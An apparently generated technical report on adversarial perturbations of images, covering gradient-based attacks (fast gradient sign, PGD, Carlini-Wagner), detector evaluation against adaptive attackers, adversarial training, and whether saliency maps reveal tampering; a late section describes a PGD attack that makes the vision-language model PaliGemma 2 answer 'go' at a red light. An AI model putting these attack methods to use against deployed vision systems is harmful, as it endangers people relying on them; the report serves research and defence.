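# Adversarial perturbations of images, and whether saliency and attention maps reveal them

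## What an altered image, a saliency map and a detector are

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an image that causes a machine-learning model to make a mistake while the image looks much the same to people. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the usual name for such altered images, adversarial examples, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They added faint patterns to photographs that AlexNet, a then prominent image classifier, had labelled correctly, and AlexNet labelled the altered copies "ostrich". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still treats this weakness as normal for a whole family of image models.

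A saliency map shows how much each part of an image contributed to a model's output. Adversarial perturbations often shift these maps, so some researchers have proposed treating a shifted map as a sign that someone altered the image. This report examines how reliable that sign is.

### Images, classifiers and gradients

A computer represents an image as an array of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) follows the usual convention of treating a grey-scale image as a list of brightness values between 0 and 1, one per pixel. A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so a small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers often give the size of a change in 255ths.

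A classifier is a function that takes this array and returns one score for each class it can assign, such as dog, ostrich or typewriter. A last step rescales the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the class with the highest number becomes the label. The function's output for a given image depends on its parameters, often many millions of them, which are set by training. In the common form of training, described in the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025), an algorithm receives labelled examples and adjusts the model to minimise a loss. For a classifier, the loss is a number that grows as the score of the correct class falls.

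Now hold the parameters fixed and ask how the loss would respond to a change in the image. The answer is the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry for every number in the array. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that one value rises. If $g_i$ is the entry for value $i$ and $r_i$ is a small change to that value, the loss moves by roughly

$$\sum_i g_i r_i .$$

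Suppose an attacker can change each value by at most $\epsilon$. If each $r_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$, every term is positive and the sum is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Random noise of the same size has random signs, so most of the terms cancel. With 150,528 terms the difference is very large, and this is much of the reason a change too faint to notice can alter the predicted label. Real networks are only approximately linear over such distances, so the sum is only a guide.

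Szegedy and colleagues compared computed perturbations with random noise on images of handwritten digits. Computed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the accuracy of the classifiers they attacked to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as strong, made the digits hard for a person to read, but a classifier still identified 51% of them correctly.

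The simplest saliency maps are made from the same gradient that the attacker uses to decide which way to push each pixel. The map and the attack are therefore probably related, but that alone doesn't settle whether the map reveals the attack.

### How large a change, to what end, with what access

Researchers commonly use three norms to measure how small a change is. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared individual changes. The $L_0$ norm, as used for images, counts the pixels that differ.

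The $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_0$ sizes of the same change can differ greatly. A grey-scale digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values. Shifting every pixel by 8/255 gives an $L_\infty$ size of 0.031, an $L_2$ size of 0.88 and an $L_0$ size of 784. Turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1 on all three measures. The two changes have nearly the same $L_2$ size, but the first is a faint haze over the whole picture and the second is a single bright dot.

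The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm. An adversarial example for an image $x$ is an image $x'$ that the classifier mislabels and that satisfies $\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon$. Published experiments typically use a budget of 8/255 per value, but attacks can succeed with far less. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made a large photo classifier err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, the smallest change the file format allows.

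Researchers use budgets of this kind for convenience. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm matches human perception perfectly, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" as a picture of real threats. The paper keeps the setting because it makes claims checkable, and because a model that fails against a tightly limited attacker will almost certainly fail against a freer one, although a model that withstands the limited attacker may still fail against the freer one.

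Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack, which is harder, requires a specific label chosen in advance, such as "ostrich". With an object detector, a model that finds and labels the objects in a scene, the attacker may only want to make it miss an object.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters and may only be able to submit images and read the resulting scores or labels. Black-box attacks can still be practical. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the resulting images on the real target. How well these images transfer varies. When Szegedy and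 colleagues tested images computed against one small digit classifier on others, error rates ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of classifiers.

### Three kinds of tampering

People may use "altered image" to mean quite different things, and evidence about one does not carry over to another.

An adversarial perturbation targets a model. It usually spreads over much of the picture, and a human viewer should notice nothing.

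Patches and triggers also target a model, but they sit in one place and a viewer can often see them. An adversarial patch is a localised pattern, digital or printed, that makes a model err. It changes pixels by more than any modest per-pixel limit would allow, but leaves most of the image untouched. NIST cites printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition, and black and white stickers on road signs that misled a sign classifier. A trigger can look just as harmless, but it works because somebody has secretly trained or modified the model to respond to it. The same mark would do nothing to a clean copy of the model, so the image alone may never explain the error.

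Edits and forgeries target human viewers. *GDD* (2026), a dataset of manipulated satellite and aerial pictures, covers three common methods. Copy-move forgery duplicates part of an image elsewhere in the same image, splicing pastes in pixels from a different image, and inpainting uses a generative model to fill a chosen region with new content. *Dual-Branch Convolutional Framework for Spatial and Frequency-Based Image Forgery Detection* (2025) states that such forgeries cast doubt on the integrity of judicial and surveillance images, among others.

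A method that finds one of these can miss the others. Software that searches for duplicated regions will miss a perturbation, which duplicates nothing. For saliency maps, the reverse problem matters more: a method that finds perturbations can miss a duplicated region. *Can Image Splicing and Copy-Move Forgery Be Detected by the Same Model?* (Nandi and Natarajan, 2026) gives the example of a duplicated act of violence inserted into a picture of a peaceful crowd. A classifier that labelled the forged picture "violence", with a saliency map highlighting the pasted figures, would be working as intended even though the picture is false.

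Face recognition provides some direct evidence. In *Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks*, Deb, Liu and Jain (2021) divided attacks into adversarial perturbations, digital manipulations and physical spoofs such as masks (a slightly different division from the one above). Existing defences were close to perfect within one category but generalised poorly across all three. Their own detector, designed for 25 attack types together, found 94.73% of attacks while wrongly flagging 0.2% of genuine faces, so a broader method is possible when its designers know which attacks to include. However, *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) still described existing methods as generally ineffective across diverse attack types.

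### Saliency maps, attention maps and the misplaced-map hypothesis

A saliency map can be computed from gradients, from the activations inside the network, or by removing parts of the image and measuring how the score changes. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses the gradient version, in which the map for a class is the derivative of the model's output with respect to the input, computed in one backward pass through the network. The bright areas are where a small change to the input would move the score most.

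Unlike a saliency map, an attention map shows weights used inside a transformer, a type of network now common in image recognition. A transformer cuts the picture into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them, and the weights set how much each patch draws on the others. These weights are an intermediate step in the computation, so a patch with a large weight may still contribute little to the final score. Researchers use the word "attention" loosely. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) describes attacks as "diverting" a network's attention, but it measures saliency maps and a related kind of map built from activations.

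For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a dog on a lawn "dog", with a saliency map that is bright over the animal's head and body and dark over the grass. After an attacker adds a perturbation, the photograph looks the same, but the label changes to "ostrich" and the bright area now lies on the grass and the fence behind the dog. Anyone who saw the second map would suspect something was wrong.

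The hypothesis behind this example is that a model that makes a wrong prediction should be relying on the wrong part of the image. Zhang and colleagues assert that a model with a wrong output "always" shows wrong saliency as well, and they built a detector on that premise. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) had proposed a more cautious version for future work in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*. They reasoned that if an attack made a model label a street as a tank, the image would contain no gun turret to highlight, so the saliency map for the turret might be scattered across the whole image and look abnormal.

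The turret argument is somewhat persuasive, but there is reason to doubt it even before measuring anything. A label depends on the pixels' values as well as their locations. A classifier could use all of the dog and nothing else in the image and still return "ostrich", and the perturbation would still fit the definition of adversarial.

Unaltered images can also produce odd maps. Hendrycks and Gimpel show a desert scene that a network labelled "lakeside", and their saliency map suggested that the network treated the clouds as water and the sky as the shore. The map helps explain the mistake, but taking it as a sign of tampering would have been a false alarm, because the image had not been altered.

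A saliency map is computed for a particular model and a particular class. The "dog" and "ostrich" maps of one unaltered photograph may differ, so a before-and-after comparison that follows the predicted label mixes the effect of the perturbation with the effect of switching classes. An examiner who has only the suspect image also has no "before" map to compare. The map can then serve as evidence only if attacks displace it and clean images, including those the model misclassifies, produce maps that are mostly where they should be.

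### Scoring a detector

A detector, in the sense used here, is a procedure that labels an input as altered or clean. It is distinct from the classifier it protects. *RAID* (2020), a proposal for one such detector, gives the standard measures. The true-positive rate is the share of altered images that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Accuracy, the share of all images that it labels correctly, is a poor substitute for the pair, as three invented detectors show on 1,000 altered and 1,000 clean images:

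| Detector | Altered, flagged | Altered, missed | Clean, flagged | Clean, passed | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 800 | 0 | 1,000 | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| B | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 200 | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| C | 900 | 100 | 50 | 950 | 90% | 5% | 92.5% |

Detectors A and B have the same accuracy, but A rarely flags an image and its flags are strong evidence, while B flags nearly everything, so its flags are weak evidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) makes the same point about an accuracy of 60% and recommends reporting at least the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

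Most detectors produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which an image is flagged. A lower threshold catches more altered images but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it (AUC or AUROC) summarizes the curve as the probability that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. However, the area also includes thresholds with false-positive rates that no examiner would accept. Hendrycks and Gimpel add that it is a poor guide when altered images are much rarer than clean ones.

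### What the attacker knows

None of these numbers means much without a description of the test behind it, including the images, the budget, the attack algorithm and, most importantly, what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker targets the classifier and does not know that a detector will inspect the image, which makes the attack unaware. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection method and how the defender trained the detector, but has to practise on a separately trained copy. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters and designs an image to fool both the classifier and the detector, which is the strongest form of adaptive attack.

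A detector can perform far worse when the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt one that was a digit classifier trained with an extra class for adversarial images. It flagged 98.5% of the digits altered by attacks that didn't take it into account. It stopped none of the attacks computed with full knowledge of it, and these changed the image by only about 10% more on average. On small colour photographs, which the designers had made no claims about, catching 70% of even the unaware attacks meant flagging 40% of the clean images.

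Security researchers generally assume that the attacker knows the method, since methods leak and get published. Carlini and colleagues therefore regard success against an unaware attacker as a bare minimum that "in no way suggests" success against anyone else. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) found that most of the detector papers it reviewed had tested some fixed attacks and then concluded that the detector withstood all of them. It adds that some papers did try adaptive attacks, which are designed with the detector in mind, but probably tried weak ones. Zhang and colleagues, who study saliency maps, tested only attacks on the classifier. They argue, without testing it, that an informed attacker could not directly apply existing joint attacks.

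This criticism of unaware trials may be a little harsh for forensic work. Someone who perturbed a photograph to get past an upload filter may never have heard of the detector an examiner runs on it years later, and in that case the unaware score is the relevant one. But the examiner would need some reason to believe that the person didn't know about the detector, and the detector's score can't provide one.

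## Attack experiments: how small changes cause wrong labels and missed objects

In a typical attack experiment, researchers feed altered image files into a model with no camera, printer or upload filter in between, and they usually have the model's parameters. Such experiments are good evidence of what a computed change can do to a model, but much weaker evidence that anyone has used one against a working system.

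### The linear argument, with numbers

The simplest classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this case to explain why tiny changes can matter so much. The weights are the gradient of the score, so, as with the loss earlier, the attacker does best by shifting every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ inputs and weights $w_i$ of average size $m$, the score then moves by

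$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n .$$

For a photograph with 150,528 values, an $m$ of 0.001 and a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), the score moves by about 4.7. With changes of the same size but random signs, and every weight of size 0.001, the typical shift (the standard deviation) is only

$$\epsilon m \sqrt{n} \approx 0.012 .$$

The aligned change is $\sqrt{n}$, or about 388, times as powerful, even though both changes have the same size under all three norms.

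Suppose the score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a dog, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Lowering the score by 4.7 divides those odds by about 110, which reduces the probability to about 8%. Lowering it by 0.012 reduces the probability only to 89.9%.

In the formula, a bigger image has a larger $n$ but the same $\epsilon$, which makes it easier to attack if the weights stay the same size. But a classifier trained on bigger images may well have smaller weights, so bigger images may not be easier to attack. The advantage over random noise doesn't depend on the weights staying the same size.

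Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% when they made every pixel lighter or darker by a quarter of the brightness range, choosing whichever direction increased the model's error. They defend this large change by arguing that the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. The added pattern had no recognisable connection to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

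Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesise that they are linear enough for the argument to apply. Designers favour components such as the ReLU, which passes positive values through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, partly because nearly linear components are easier to train. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had suggested instead that adversarial examples occupy rare pockets, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every image. When Goodfellow and colleagues tracked a network's scores for a digit while changing the image along the attack direction, they found long unbroken stretches of wrong labels, which fits the linear account better than the pocket account.

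*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) concludes that the linear explanation's fundamental assumption is false. A network built from ReLUs is exactly linear inside each of many small regions. In the paper's measurements, the original and attacked images lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the fast gradient sign direction (described below) than along a random direction.

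That seems too strong in one respect. The score along a path can be nearly linear even if the path crosses many boundaries, as long as the slope changes little at each one. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's raw score rose almost in a straight line between the original and the altered image, with a correlation above 0.9. The linear argument is probably a workable approximation, but not exact.

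Depth may add to the effect, because each layer can enlarge the change it receives from the layer before. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the most that each of AlexNet's eight layers could enlarge a change, and these limits ranged from 2.75 to 11 times. Multiplied together, they give an upper limit of nearly 800,000 times for the whole network. Szegedy and colleagues note that a high limit doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, although a low one would rule them out.

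### Computing the perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues treated the attack as a search for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier assign a chosen label $l$ to the image $x$. They approximated it by minimising

$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x + r,\, l)$$

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The first term penalises large changes and the second penalises any label other than $l$, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between them. On 64 AlexNet images, the average distortion was 0.0065, or less than two brightness levels out of 255. The search was slow, though, which made it impractical to generate adversarial examples in bulk.

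The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a year later, replaces the search with one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the set of model parameters and $y$ is the correct label. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value, keeps only the signs, and shifts each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the desired label and shifts each value in the direction that lowers it. On a linear two-class model, no other change of at most $\epsilon$ per value raises the loss more.

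The single step is cruder on deep networks but still effective. With a budget of 0.25, a network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A network for small colour photographs misclassified 87.15% at a budget of 0.1, measured after preprocessing. A gradient measured at the original image is a poor guide to the network's behaviour far from that image, so larger budgets don't necessarily raise the error rate much. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels.

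Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of a model's resistance. The update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\!\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right),$$

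where $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of permitted changes and $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge.

If a pixel has brightness 100 and the attack has a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2, four upward steps bring the pixel to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If the sign of the pixel's gradient later flips because the other pixels have changed, the pixel starts moving back down, a correction that a one-step attack cannot make.

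Mądry and colleagues usually started PGD from a random point within the budget. For several images they repeated the attack from 100,000 starting points, and the final losses were all very similar. The perturbations from different runs were nevertheless far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees. One image can therefore have many different perturbations that work about equally well, which makes a single characteristic pattern unlikely. Because the losses were so similar, they also conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They supported this with experiments but did not prove it.

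Carlini and Wagner went back to looking for the smallest change, with a better objective. For a target label $t$, their $L_2$ attack minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\!\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the change and $Z(x')_i$ is the raw score of class $i$. Suppose "dog" scores 12 and "ostrich", the target, scores 5. Then $f$ is 7, and the attack has a reason to raise "ostrich" or lower "dog". Once the two scores are level, $f$ reaches zero. With $\kappa$ at zero the attack stops pushing there and spends its remaining effort on making the change smaller. With $\kappa$ at 5 it continues until "ostrich" leads by 5, which costs a larger change but gives a more confident error.

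In practice the attack proceeds as follows:

1. Write each pixel as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and adjust $w_i$ freely instead of the pixel.
2. Pick a value of $c$ and run gradient descent on the objective, for up to 10,000 steps in their comparison of objectives.
3. Search for the smallest $c$ that still gives the target label. If $c$ is too small the attack fails, and if it is too large the attack changes the image more than it needs to.
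4. Round the pixels to whole brightness levels, and if the rounding undoes the attack, adjust single pixels until it works again.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of $f$. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss that earlier work had mostly suggested, and it needed about three times as much distortion as the best.

They then compared their $L_\infty$ attack with one-step and many-step gradient sign attacks on Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet photographs. Each cell gives the largest change to any value in an image, averaged across images, with the success rate in brackets. Values run from 0 to 1, so one brightness level is about 0.004.

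| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (one step) | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |
| Iterative gradient sign (many steps) | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

A one-step attack works as well as the most elaborate search when any wrong label will do, but the search works better when the attacker wants a particular label. Even the least likely label required changing each pixel value by only two or three brightness levels, well under the usual test limit of 8.

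Some attacks change only a few pixels, and one of these uses a saliency map to choose them. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which Papernot and colleagues proposed, computes how strongly each pixel affects the target label's score, changes the most influential pair of pixels, and repeats. Carlini and Wagner's later attack starts with every pixel available to change and repeatedly excludes those that contribute least. On small colour photographs, it needed to change an average of 13 pixels to produce a randomly chosen label, compared with 58 for the saliency method. On Inception v3, it needed to change an average of 48 of the 89,401 pixels to produce some wrong label.

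Carlini and Wagner built these attacks to test defensive distillation, a training method that had reportedly cut attack success from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded on every image. The method had made the raw scores about 100 times larger, which pushed the final probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded their gradients to zero. Earlier attacks failed because they had no gradient to follow, even though adversarial examples still existed. A saliency map computed from those probabilities would presumably have been blank too, for both clean and altered images.

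### How a model misses an object

An object detector proposes many candidate boxes within an image, rather than giving the whole image one label. It assigns each box a confidence score and discards those that score below a threshold. An attacker can therefore make the detector miss a pedestrian by lowering the score of every box around the pedestrian below the threshold, without making the model label the pedestrian as something else.

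The calculation is the same as before with a different loss. The attacker adds up the confidence scores of all the boxes that overlap the object, because if only the highest-scoring box were suppressed, the object detector would report the next one. The attacker then computes the gradient of that sum with respect to the pixels and changes the pixels to reduce the sum. Suppose the detector reports boxes that score above 0.5, and three boxes around a pedestrian score 0.92, 0.81 and 0.60. On the log-odds scale, the attacker has to lower them by about 2.4, 1.5 and 0.4. Each of these is less than the 4.7 in the linear example, though one perturbation has to lower all three scores.

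Szegedy and colleagues ran an early, simpler experiment with the same structure. They took a network of about a billion parameters that had learned from unlabelled YouTube images and trained a classifier on its output to tell whether an image contained a car. They show randomly chosen cars that the classifier recognised, next to faintly perturbed copies that it did not. They give no success rate, and a yes-or-no classifier has no bounding boxes to suppress, so the experiment shows only that a faint perturbation can make a classifier miss a car.

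When an attack makes an object detector miss an object, the detector may report nothing at that location, leaving no wrong label to explain with a saliency map. An examiner then has to choose which discarded box or absent class to map, and may have no reason to look there at all.

### Why perturbations work on other models

Perturbations computed for one model often fool another, which is harder to explain than a model's weakness to perturbations computed for it. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits in half and trained a network on each half. Images altered to fool one network gave the other an error rate of only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. When they increased the perturbation's standard deviation from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that strength caused only 2.7%. The networks shared no training images,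 so memorised quirks of particular images can't explain the effect.

Goodfellow and colleagues offer a linear explanation for why a perturbation made for one model also fools others. If a perturbation works because of its direction, it will also work on any model whose gradient points roughly the same way, and models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights. They attacked a deep network and gave the altered images to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A much less linear type of model agreed with the deep network only 54.3% of the time when both were wrong.

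Some perturbations don't depend on the picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes faint patterns that each change a network's label on most natural images and carry over well to other networks. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) shows how to compute such patterns from the Jacobian, a matrix of the rates at which a layer's outputs change with each input. Multiplying a tiny perturbation by this matrix predicts the change in the layer's outputs fairly well, so the attacker looks for the direction that the matrix stretches the most, called a singular vector.

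How well an attack transfers between models is limited and depends on how they were trained. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but only 50.0% after a seven-step PGD attack made with full access to the network. Accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack was computed on a separately trained copy. It was 86.0%, almost the same as on clean images, when the attack was computed on a copy with ordinary training. An altered image can therefore fool the model it was made for and leave a similar model's answer unchanged, which matters to an examiner who doesn't know which model the attacker targeted.

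### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that perturbations work because they contain information that really does help to classify images. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

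$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0 .$$

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has done the worst permitted thing to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0 .$$

Suppose a feature for ear shape averages 0.8 in favour of the correct class, a feature for a faint texture averages 0.1, and an attacker can shift either by 0.3. In the worst case, ear shape still averages 0.5, but the texture averages −0.2, which favours the wrong class. Both features help on clean images, so ordinary training teaches a model to use both, although a person would notice only the ears.

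Ilyas and colleagues assigned each CIFAR-10 training image a new target label and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier choose that label. They then recorded the target as the correct answer, so a picture that plainly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier only on these apparently mislabelled pictures, and it did well when tested on unaltered photographs with the true labels. The visible content of its training images had been useless or misleading, so it must have learned about real cats from the perturbations.

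The most telling version used a fixed rule to assign targets, such as "cat" for every dog. A model that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs "cat" and fail the test. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both this version and the one with random targets. Both times, the new classifier performed well above a trivial level on the original test set.

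In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. For each image, they adjusted an unrelated picture until the last internal layer of a model trained to resist attack responded to both in nearly the same way. The adjusted picture then contained, in theory, only the features that the resistant model used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier with good accuracy and some resistance to attack. When they used an ordinary model to make the pictures instead, the classifier had good accuracy but almost no resistance.

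The replication by Crawford and colleagues makes this second result look much weaker. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, their adversarially trained model classified 61.6% of attacked images correctly, while a model trained normally on the supposedly robust images classified only 2.0% correctly. They conclude that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features.

Other replies dispute what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless statistical patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives this view some support. It averages the perturbations that many networks produce for the same image, which cancels out the noise peculiar to each network and leaves recognisable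 shapes, including a frog. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) is more sceptical, arguing that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. Its title denies that they are real features in that sense.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged from the start that some adversarial examples don't exploit useful features. Crawford and colleagues call these adversarial bugs. To find them, they train four more copies of the attacked model from different random starting points and compare the copies' outputs for the original and altered images. If the copies respond as though the altered image belonged to another class, the perturbation has changed features that all the models use. If their outputs barely change, it has exploited a flaw specific to the attacked model.

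With very small perturbation budgets, a sizeable share of successful attacks were bugs, while with larger budgets most used shared features. Bugs were also more fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to images altered by an ordinary PGD attack, and the false label survived 95.1% of the time. For images they had designed not to fool separately trained copies of the model, the false label survived only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of the images returned to their original label.

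I think the first experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is convincing evidence that perturbations can contain generalisable information, though the later work shows that this is only part of the explanation. This is a problem for saliency maps because, if a perturbation works by altering the dog's own nose and whiskers, a map could still highlight the dog while the label changes. Ilyas and colleagues also warn that explanation methods designed to look sensible to people can hide features that the model uses. Maps made this way might therefore leave out the features that the attack exploited.

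### Adversarial training and what it costs

The main defence is to train the model on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker's inner problem is to find the change that raises the loss the most, and the defender's outer problem is to choose parameters that keep that loss low. In practice, each round of training runs PGD on a batch of images, then trains the model on the altered copies with their correct labels.

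The attack used in training has to be strong. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against one-step attacks with large budgets learned to recognise the limited set of images those attacks produce, and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters. Some small networks assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD, although ordinary training worked on them.

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with changes of up to 8 brightness levels lowered a large network's accuracy on clean images from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack. Adversarial training doesn't always lower clean accuracy. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training partly on one-step attacks slightly lowered the clean error rate, from 0.94% to 0.84% in their first trial.

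RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models from many research groups with the same set of attacks, called AutoAttack. *Initial Query*, a test prompt on Carlini's website, includes a copy of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 table from about 2024. The top model there, published in 2023, classified 93.27% of clean images correctly and 71.07% of attacked ones. That is a real improvement on 45.8%, especially as AutoAttack is generally a harder test than 20 steps of PGD, and newer models may have done better. But the top model needed 50 million additional synthetic training images, and out of every 100 test images, there were still about 22 that it classified correctly when clean but not when attacked.

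Even those figures are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them, and RobustBench invites people to submit one. They also apply only to a specified kind of change. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, and an examiner can infer little from the top score about full-size photographs, larger perturbations or printed patterns.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and produce text, are also vulnerable to these attacks, even though they have no fixed list of labels. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates an attack on PaliGemma 2, an openly available model from Google. PaliGemma 2 converts the image into a series of tokens, the units that a language model works with, and adds them to the tokens of the question. It then scores every possible next token. If it always picks the highest-scoring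 one, it acts as a classifier whose classes are all the possible tokens.

NVIDIA used a photograph of a red traffic light and the fixed question "should I stop or go?". The unaltered image produced "stop". The attacker had full access to the model and could change only the image. The loss was the score of "stop" minus the score of "go", and PGD lowered it step by step:

| Step | Score of "stop" | Score of "go" |
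|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 |

By step 8 the answer had changed, and by step 20 the model rated "go" more than three thousand times as likely as "stop". Most of the change came from a drop in the score for "stop", which fell about 7.6 points between steps 4 and 20, while "go" rose about 1.9. The same procedure could also make the model answer "eject", a word the designers of a driving system might never have planned for.

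The demonstration used one photograph and one question, both known to the attacker in advance, and NVIDIA gives no success rate over a larger set of images. The demonstration doesn't show that anyone could make a car run a red light. When NVIDIA confined the change to a patch that imitated a sticker, the result depended so heavily on exact placement and lighting that NVIDIA judged a physical version unlikely to work without further optimisation.

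## Before-and-after measurements: how attacks change saliency and attention maps

Researchers test whether attacks change saliency maps by computing a map for a clean image, attacking the image, and computing the map again. Their results conflict, partly because they use different formulas for the map.

### Maps from input gradients

Write $y^c$ for a model's raw score for class $c$, and $x_{ijk}$ for the value of the image at row $i$, column $j$ and colour $k$. The plain gradient map gives each pixel the size of its largest colour gradient:

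$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right| .$$

The brightest areas of a saliency map aren't necessarily where the evidence for the class is. If a model already classifies an image as a dog with high confidence because of the dog's face, a small change to the face may hardly affect the score, so the face can look dark on the map.

Gradient maps are also usually noisy and difficult to understand, according to *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020). A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region and changes abruptly at the boundaries. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of map methods, uses this to explain how a tiny change to an image can greatly alter the map while the prediction stays nearly the same.

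SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the maps of $N$ noisy copies of the image:

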